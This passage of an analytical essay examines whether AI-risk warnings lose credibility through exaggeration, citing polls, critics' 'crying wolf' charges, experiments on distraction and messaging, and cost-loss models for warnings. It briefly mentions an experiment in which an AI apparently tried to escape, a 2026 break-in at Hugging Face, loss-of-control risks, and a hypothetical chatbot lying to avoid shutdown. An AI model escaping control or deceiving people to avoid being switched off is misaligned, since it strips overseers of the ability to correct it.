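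The public also shows little sign of having noticed the failures. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, up from 58% in March 2025. Three quarters said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI, yet 64% expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting job losses had risen from 56% to 70% in the year to March. Most Americans still believe the near-term warnings, so disbelief in those warnings can't be what makes them doubt the catastrophic one.

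Almost no one has measured the third link, trust in the speaker. Gallup found that people had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people tend not to think AI companies will manage AI responsibly on their own. But a person may distrust Anthropic to handle AI because she believes what Anthropic says about its dangers. To measure trust in the speaker, pollsters would need to ask every year whether people believe what particular companies, scientists and campaigners say about the risk.

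### Kevin Roose and the search for failed forecasts

National averages could stay steady while a few hundred officials, investors and journalists came to take the warning less seriously. That might matter more than a shift in public opinion, because a senator who stops returning a researcher's calls does more to block a safety law than thousands of voters who become slightly less worried, especially when so few voters treat AI as a priority (only 6% in Jain's poll put it among their top two issues).

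Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, described such a loss in late 2024, around the time YouGov recorded its lowest figure. While chairing a discussion among technologists at the newspaper's DealBook Summit, he said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were discounting their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose talks to many people in the industry, so his impression is some evidence, but he named nobody who had changed their mind.

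Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, replied that the accusers never cited the forecasts that had supposedly failed. She examined three documents they usually point to: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, a one-sentence statement on extinction that many leading researchers signed, and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of the danger. None gave a date for catastrophe. Hinton had said in 2023 that machines might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so on her reading nobody can call that a false alarm until 2043.

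She then asked publicly on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. She received none that met her standard, which she admitted was high. The replies did include some embarrassments:

- A 2023 report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict controls on models above a certain amount of training computation, on the ground that they might pose an existential risk. Meta had already released a model above that line, with no disaster.
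- A protest group, StopAI, had reportedly claimed that every model above the same line risked causing extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse couldn't confirm this, but thought it the plainest case of crying wolf.
- Yudkowsky refuses to say when the catastrophe will come. This protects him from being wrong, and also gives sceptics a fair reason for suspicion.

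The search was narrow, as she acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and most of her followers already agreed with her. People who remember a failed forecast may also not bother to look it up for a stranger. More important for this question, she was looking for failed forecasts of catastrophe, so an exaggerated claim about deepfakes would not have counted. When people brought up GPT-2, she correctly answered that OpenAI had delayed it over misuse, not over the end of the world. But a premature warning about misuse is the kind of error Scott Alexander feared.

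The discussion under her reply included one example closer to what he feared. A researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had made it sound as though his team had caught an AI trying to escape in the real world, when they had set up the situation as an experiment. Another reader found that the post mostly repeated the researcher's own words and never mentioned the real world, but they still disagreed about whether leaving out the experimental set-up was misleading. If experts can't agree whether a short post exaggerates, audiences will often find a summary exaggerated even when its writer thought it was fair.

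Hastings-Woodhouse accepted that people like her will have cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within about ten years.

### If the catastrophe is slow to arrive

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, had raised that possibility in 2023. He feared that the campaign to publicise extinction risk had succeeded too early, because dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. In that case, people would see the benefits of ordinary AI and the near-term harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but no catastrophe. He imagined that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly", just as the real danger was approaching and politicians most needed to act.

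Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry was the reverse of Alexander's. He thought that the warnings about the present would mostly come true, and that the catastrophic warning would lose credibility because it came too soon. Both problems could affect the same speaker, and an observer who saw only the loss of trust could not tell which had caused it.

One reader answered that even if dangerous AI were decades away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033, so hardly anyone would look back on the warnings as foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. But another reader expected people enjoying AI's benefits to accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful. YouGov's polls since then partly support both Ó hÉigeartaigh and his first critic. Concern fell ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, then rose again as AI improved, much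 as the critic expected. Nobody can properly judge Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast until 2028 at the earliest.

### Officials and investors

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the most prominent official version of the charge in August 2025. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had expected the leading model to start improving itself and leave every rival behind, but the top companies' models still performed similarly. He added that predictions of huge job losses were also overhyped. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and former investor, wrote that month that events had in effect disproved the idea that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work.

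Sacks declared the forecast wrong before its date had arrived. The best-known scenario of the kind he described, *AI 2027*, was published that April and placed the decisive events in 2027. He already opposed strict AI regulation and, like Fred Singer with the Kuwait fires, may have found a new argument for that position. He listed the predicted job losses as a second failure, but did not say that they had made him doubt the other predictions.

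Sarah Guo, who runs the venture capital firm Conviction, told Roose's panel that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. Hastings-Woodhouse looked into this and found nobody who had seriously argued that either would wipe out humanity. She did find that Victorian doctors had worried that train travel would drive passengers mad, and that New Yorkers had good reason to fear badly installed electric wires.

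The table sorts the main accusations by what is supposed to have failed.

| Who makes the charge | What they say failed | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | AI would take people's jobs | Near-term harm |
| Critics of OpenAI's caution in 2019 | GPT-2 was too dangerous to release | Near-term harm, often misremembered as a forecast of doom |
| Sacks | One model would race ahead of the rest; AI would destroy huge numbers of jobs | A step in a catastrophe forecast; near-term harm |
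| Krishnan | AI would soon match human abilities | A step in a catastrophe forecast |
| Roose, describing others | New systems would end the world | Catastrophe forecast |
| Guo | Trains and electricity would end the world | Other people's fears about other technologies |
| Critics of early limits on computation | Fairly small models needed strict control | Call for regulation |

Only Jones, the critics of GPT-2 and, in part, Sacks point to a near-term harm. Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf, but they are usually complaining about catastrophe forecasts, real or imagined. The complaint about regulation is the weakest, because someone can sensibly want controls on a model that is 99% likely to be harmless. Setting the limit too low may waste money without showing that anyone made a false prediction.

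The argument has continued despite the incidents of 2026. Jones wrote his essay in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any official who accused the movement of crying wolf has withdrawn the charge. Some politicians want action, and The Straits Times names Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, on the right. Trump rejected Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence because, according to The Blaze, he wants America to lead the AI race. A politician who reasons that way would probably make the same decision even if every earlier warning had been accurate.

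### Alarm as advertising

Some critics of these warnings don't rely on a failed prediction. Serazio, for example, charges that extinction warnings also serve as advertising. In a related criticism, Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening governments into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that fear is good marketing, and cites Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s. Edison sold direct current, and tried to turn the public against George Westinghouse's alternating current by arranging for people to see it kill animals. He spread alarm about a competitor's product while insisting that his own was safe, whereas AI companies warn about their own products. The comparison has limits, since investors may value a dangerous technology for its power, which a household choosing its electricity supply would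 not.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said the industry should slow AI development. Their statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because an industry-wide slowdown would hold back their competitors too.

The public does not seem to have dismissed the warnings as mere advertising. In the CBS poll, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, even though few trusted the companies to manage it alone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% feared that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who thought the warnings were only advertising would have no particular reason to want more protection from AI. But neither poll asked about the companies' motives, and someone could believe both that a company is exaggerating for profit and that it is careless.

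## What happens when present and catastrophic AI risks are publicised together

Campaigners and scientists often warn of present harms and catastrophe in the same letter, report or advertisement. If distrust of one claim spreads to another, combining them should make that more likely, because readers see both claims together and from the same people.

### Four public warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and had 27,565 signatures by early May. The letter raises both kinds of risk in four consecutive questions. The first two are whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda and whether we should automate all the jobs. The other two are whether we should develop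 minds that might replace us and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. The proposed remedies also cover both kinds of risk, from watermarks on synthetic content to public funding for technical safety research.

The questions about jobs and propaganda are not forecasts, so later elections and employment figures could not prove them wrong. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories predict "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)", but they give no date. Several signatories also made more specific claims separately. Michael Osborne had helped estimate that computers could take over 47% of American employment, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were talking that spring about "the last human election". The first work in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose lead author, Emily Bender, calls the idea of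 machines destroying humanity a fantasy.

The Center for AI Safety left present harms out of the statement it released in May 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. People who saw only that sentence had no claim about present harms to check. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre mentioned a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and said that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. It named present harms only in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where its director, Dan Hendrycks, lists malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

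The Future of Life Institute's next big statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October 2025. The statement lists no harms. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists lost livelihoods, lost freedoms, threats to national security and possibly extinction, but as results of a race to superintelligence. Individual signatories raised present harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for instance, objected to AI that would "groom our kids".

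The announcement also contains an exaggeration that any reader can check. The institute's poll found that only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, presented the 5% figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But a respondent could reject unregulated development and still want America to build superintelligence first, and others may have had no opinion. Tegmark overstated public opposition rather than a harm, but a reader who noticed might wonder how carefully he handles other figures.

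Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of risk in much more detail in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They discuss scams, fake sexual images, cyberattacks, jobs and dependence on chatbots alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and grade the evidence for each. They report no effect so far on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in exposed occupations such as writing. They say AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control, though relevant abilities were improving. They relied on evidence published before December 2025, well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

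People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI worked on that report together. Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers. They may not all agree with everything in it.

The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and said that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would deal with the wider concerns. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it is also what critics mean when they complain that catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms.

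### Does reading about extinction make people care less about present harms?

One version of the distraction hypothesis is about individuals, who might read about extinction and stop worrying about biased software. The other is about institutions, which have limited money and time.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first version in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

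Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present risks such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep tone and political slant similar across the groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

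Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might conflate an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

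The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large occurring by chance if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once.

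| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

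Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It is the only result in the table that favours the distraction hypothesis.

The fall in impact seen in the second experiment did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi report an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for the third, which implies a plausible range of about −0.18 to +0.40 for the change in impact. That rules out a fall as large as the one in the second experiment, but not a fall of about a sixth of a point. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third rated them all.

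Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Their participants thought immediate risks were more likely but rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were taking human extinction literally. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His results support him at least to the extent that a few alarming headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss bias and job losses.

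### Money and official attention

The distraction argument is stronger when applied to institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test. The public might still care about wrongful arrests while the officials who could prevent them focus on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

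Critics can point to real examples. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. People trained with that money went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A legislator who asks for expert advice may therefore find many more people ready to discuss loss of control than welfare software.

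*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the people setting these priorities mostly live in rich countries. It argues that ranking extinction as the most important risk can lead them to ignore people who are suffering now, and gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a problem before modern chatbots existed. But it says existential risks should not be played down entirely.

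These examples show that catastrophic risk gets attention and money, but the critics also need to show that present harms would otherwise have got them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment boom and the fear of extinction, rather than the fear causing the boom. Even if the fear did cause the boom, more investment would not necessarily draw attention away from current harms. The paper accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

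Grants from the first year of widespread extinction warnings suggest that money was not moving away from work on AI's current harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

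Google searches about algorithmic bias, or the people and groups who campaign on it, also generally had no clear association with searches about AI and extinction from the start of 2022 to late 2023. When interest in extinction was higher, interest in copyright was lower and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was higher.

This evidence doesn't settle the question, because foundations take months to approve a grant and a shift in their priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023. AI had also suddenly become famous, so groups working on present harms might have received even more if extinction had not been in the news. The hundreds of millions from technology donors still far exceed these grants, though donors who fear extinction might never have given that money to groups fighting biased software.

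The best evidence against the critics is probably President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses even though it came at the height of the extinction debate. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Narayanan has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He thinks people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

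### Which messages persuade people

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments reveal little about lost credibility. They measured how warnings of catastrophe affect views of present harms, whereas Scott Alexander worries about how exaggerated warnings of present harms affect belief in warnings of catastrophe. The data are public, so anyone could check how the headlines about discrimination and misinformation affected beliefs about extinction. But no participant learned that a headline was false or exaggerated. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing the same people warn about one thing after another for years, and none of the 19 outcomes measured was trust in the people giving the warnings.

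No published experiment seems to have shown people warnings about both near-term and catastrophic AI risks, revealed that the near-term warning was exaggerated, and then measured belief in the catastrophic one. Campaigners have instead tested which messages work best.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. If these explanations are right, it would be hard to move people to act with extinction warnings even if every earlier prediction had come true.

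Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should mobilise people around everyday worries and use the resulting pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Their main example is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They note that searches about AI regulation, which had been close to zero, rose when the press reported such stories in August 2025. They acknowledge that vivid cases can make people think an event is more common than it may be, but recommend stories of real present-day harms "regardless of how common they may be". Telling a true story of this kind is not lying, but if listeners come away with a false idea of how often it happens and later discover this, the campaigner has set off the chain of events that Alexander described.

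Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing warnings that combine present and catastrophic AI risks. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women in late July and August 2026. It expected that starting with current concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children would "harness that credibility" for the catastrophic warning that followed.

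In the first round this was not enough. The script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They now found plausible what they had dismissed as conjecture in July.

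Evidence seems to have persuaded people where authority and shared concern about the present had not. However, Engagious describes no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the improvement may have had more than one cause. One of those other changes was to a near-term warning. The first script included the claim that AI is making people dumber, which did not impress participants who used AI, because they did not think it had made *them* dumber. Like the pupils who had tried cannabis, they could check the warning against their own experience. The second script instead described AI as dehumanising, which participants received much better. So the catastrophic warning failed in the round with an implausible near-term claim and succeeded in the round without one. Alexander would have predicted that result, but so would anyone who thought the Hugging Face story caused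 the improvement. Testing all four combinations of the two changes would have separated their effects.

The participants doubted exaggerated good news too. They did not believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy in a script of optimistic claims about AI that Engagious tried.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how an audience responded to a direct argument that AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

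Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

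This is weak evidence about the wider public. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour listening to Soares, who wanted them to. Soares also helped to write up the results. The survey could not show the effect of exaggeration, because the audience heard about extinction from a speaker nobody had discredited.

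### For and against joining the warnings

Describing present harms can make catastrophe easier to imagine, as Stuart Russell's book tried to do. Present harms may also contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the 2023 pause letter cites, argues that today's systems could affect the risk of extinction from sources people already worry about. For example, software could spread false reports during a nuclear crisis. People who accept this argument have an honest reason to discuss present and catastrophic risks together.

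In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) gives another reason to address present and catastrophic AI risks together. He worried that specialists in one kind of risk would overlook its connections with the other. Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's centre for existential risk, was responding to the journal Nature, which had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He asked why anyone should have to choose. His reply is a good answer to the demand for silence about extinction, but it doesn't show that a single campaign should cover both kinds of risk.

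Publicising present and catastrophic risks together can build a larger coalition, and politicians may not care which fear won each supporter. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures on its superintelligence statement, including those of Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. People who fear for their jobs, their children or their souls can sign alongside those who fear extinction. In the Engagious groups, participants backed six policies, including incident reporting and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

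The same breadth means that one member's mistakes can damage the credibility of the whole coalition. A hostile reader can pick the weakest item from a long list of harms and judge the rest by it. People outside the coalition could also lose credibility, as Bender might if readers of the pause letter assumed that she shared its signatories' fears. Some people worried about extinction already complain that the Trump administration associates the word "safety" with AI ethics and therefore ignores them. If they are right, this is the same-group spillover seen in the airline experiments, though the trigger here is hostility to a political cause rather than a broken oxygen mask.

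Leaving out present harms does not guarantee that a warning about catastrophic AI risk will be credible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked at why some people reject the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. It suggested that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, because people care strongly about those causes or don't find the comparison credible. Its data did not clearly show such a backlash.

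Suspicion about the motives behind warnings may damage their credibility more than mistakes in them do. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Since then, advocates have begun paying online video-makers to spread the warning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Viewers who learn that a warning was sponsored have a reason to doubt it, even if it is true.

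Campaigns that combine present and catastrophic risks also create the suspicion that campaigners raise jobs and children only because these topics test well with audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues and Engagious both describe that strategy openly, so an opponent need only quote them. Someone who campaigned about jobs because she feared extinction might get every figure right and still look as if she were using her listeners' worries to promote a different cause.

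## The cost of staying silent, and ways to warn without losing trust

An expert who fears losing credibility can protect it by saying nothing, but if the danger is real, the silence harms other people.

### Why experts keep quiet

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half learned that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. Willingness to warn averaged 4.56 out of 7 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group.

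On these figures, the warning was worth giving. Even if "millions" meant only two million, a 5% chance comes to 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each death it could be expected to prevent.

Another study tested whether the low probability discouraged people. Some of its 539 American participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million, which makes the expected number of deaths almost the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to hide their identity when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants were more willing to pay than Americans for either storm.

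Caviola and colleagues also asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. Some were given a 1% chance of losing $100 million and others a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Officials were more inclined to write anonymously when the loss was unlikely, though the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Similarly, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences expected to worry more about criticism if they warned of an unlikely but major AI risk than if they warned of a likely, moderate one (3.56 against 2.96).

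These answers are about imagined situations, and the differences are modest. Even people who had to give their names were, on average, slightly above the midpoint in their willingness to warn about the virus. Still, the result for AI researchers suggests that someone who worries about both job losses and extinction has a social reason to talk mainly about jobs, which an audience can check more easily.

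The fear of blame is also realistic. When Caviola and colleagues asked judges and lawyers to assess a decision to warn, the respondents thought it less justified if the harm had not occurred, even though the person who gave the warning could not have known whether it would. People were much more willing to warn when somebody else had already done so, which makes the first warning the hardest to give and probably the most useful.

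Caviola and colleagues propose a system that would let experts warn anonymously, publishing their evidence and qualifications but not their names. In the virus study, however, participants were assured that decision-makers would take anonymous warnings seriously. Real officials might not, because they couldn't look up an anonymous expert's past mistakes, and the expert could exaggerate without damaging their own reputation. A less drastic idea is to regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones. It is harder to call people alarmist for answering a question, but the ten studies did not test this.

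### How many false alarms are worth raising

Katja Grace thinks people have come to treat even one warning that doesn't come true as a disgrace. Several people have asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She probably told them she remembered no such thing, but she now thinks this answer accepts that a single false warning would have been shameful. People who expect to get only one chance to warn will wait until the danger is obvious. By her arithmetic, up to 99 false alarms can be worth raising to stop one wolf attack.

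One reader objected that the shepherd and the villagers may have different stakes. For the shepherd, a wolf might be a hundred times as bad as an alarm, but for his neighbours only ten times as bad. If he calls them out whenever he sees a 5% chance of a wolf, each trip puts a neighbour to 1 unit of trouble and saves her, on average, only 0.5, so she would be sensible to stop coming even if she believed him.

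The same can happen with AI. A campaigner may count the loss of all future generations, while a voter thinks mainly of her own family over the next thirty years. She may then reject an expensive precaution that the campaigner thinks is obviously worthwhile. More accurate warnings won't remove that disagreement, and the campaigner would be wrong to take it as a sign of distrust.

Forecasters call Grace's threshold the cost-loss rule. Under this rule, acting is justified when the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* likewise states that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

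The rule leaves out lost trust, but it is easy to add. Suppose an alarm costs 1 and the harm would cost 100, so that a warning is normally worthwhile above 1%. Suppose also that each false alarm cuts the response to later warnings by one percentage point, and that a later catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would cost 10,000. The lost response then costs, on average,

0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

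The speaker pays this only if the alarm is false. With *p* as the chance of the present harm, warning is worthwhile when

100*p* > 1 + 5(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 6/105, or about 6%. The answer depends heavily on how much response each false alarm destroys.

| Later response lost per false alarm | Chance of harm above which to warn |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.5% |
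| 1 percentage point | 5.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 21% |

Nobody has measured that loss for warnings about technology, so campaigners can't use the table to decide what to do. But it does show that campaigners have the most reason to be careful if they expect to need the public's trust later for something much bigger.

The threshold rises much less when the warning is about a catastrophe. Suppose the precaution costs 100 and the catastrophe would cost 10,000, so the ratio is still one to a hundred. If a false alarm again destroys trust worth 5, the threshold rises only from 1% to 1.05%. Preserving credibility is therefore a reason to withhold some warnings about small harms, but hardly a reason to keep quiet about a large danger.

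Silence can also reduce trust. Eiser and White's imaginary plant managers lost a great deal of trust when they missed a real danger and hid the fact. If a harm the speaker failed to mention also destroyed trust worth 5, the threshold in the first example would fall from 5.7% to 5.5%.

### Warning later, or giving the number

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) account for lost trust in the rule for when to issue weather warnings. They start with the fable. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, while losing three sheep at $200 each would cost $600. On these figures, the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and Roulston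 and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

In the simplest version of their model, the forecaster gives every probability from 0 to 100% equally often, and warns the public whenever it is above some threshold *t*. The share of people who obey also equals *t*, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets only 10% of people to act. If precautions cost almost nothing, the loss they prevent is proportional to

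*t*(1 − *t*²)

The first *t* is the share of people who obey, and the bracket shrinks as the forecaster leaves more of the dangerous days without a warning. The product is largest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule.

The best threshold for warning changes if the public is more tolerant of false alarms. In one case, where acting costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is a probability of about 30%. By Roulston and Smith's formula, about 79% of people would then obey, compared with 40% if the forecaster warned at 1%. The average cost to society falls by more than half.

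But waiting for more confidence helps much less with rare events. If strong forecasts are rare and the public is intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold saves less than 5%, because the forecaster is hardly ever sure enough to warn. Somebody who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% is in roughly that position, and may never say anything if she waits until she is 58% sure.

Roulston and Smith assumed a rate at which people stop obeying warnings after false alarms, and admitted that the real relationship between the two is poorly understood. The simplest version of their model is probably too pessimistic. In the southeastern United States, almost nine in ten tornado warnings are false alarms, but many people still say they act on the warnings.

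Their advice to forecasters, which is to give only probabilities, doesn't depend on getting this right. A forecaster who just says "take cover" has to guess how much each listener could lose and how many false alarms each will tolerate. If the forecaster gives the probability instead, listeners can decide for themselves, and those with less to lose can choose not to take cover without thinking the forecaster dishonest.

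### The small wolf

Sometimes the present harm is minor but looks like an early form of the feared catastrophe. *Should we cry "wolf"?* gives the example of shepherds who spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua, which is too small to do serious damage. The AI equivalent might be a chatbot that tells a clumsy lie to avoid being switched off.

The essay suggests several reasons to raise the alarm even about a small wolf. People who ignore a wolf the size of a chihuahua may go on to ignore one the size of a corgi, then a sheepdog. If the villagers come, they get practice at responding, and if they don't, the shepherds can use that failure to argue for better defences. A cunning enough wolf might also be pretending to be small.

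On the other hand, people who are warned of a catastrophe and then see only a minor harm may decide that those who warned them lied, and ignore the next warning. Those giving the warning could also be mistaken about what they have seen. In some cases it might be better to say nothing and let a minor harm happen, since that could teach the public more than a warning would.

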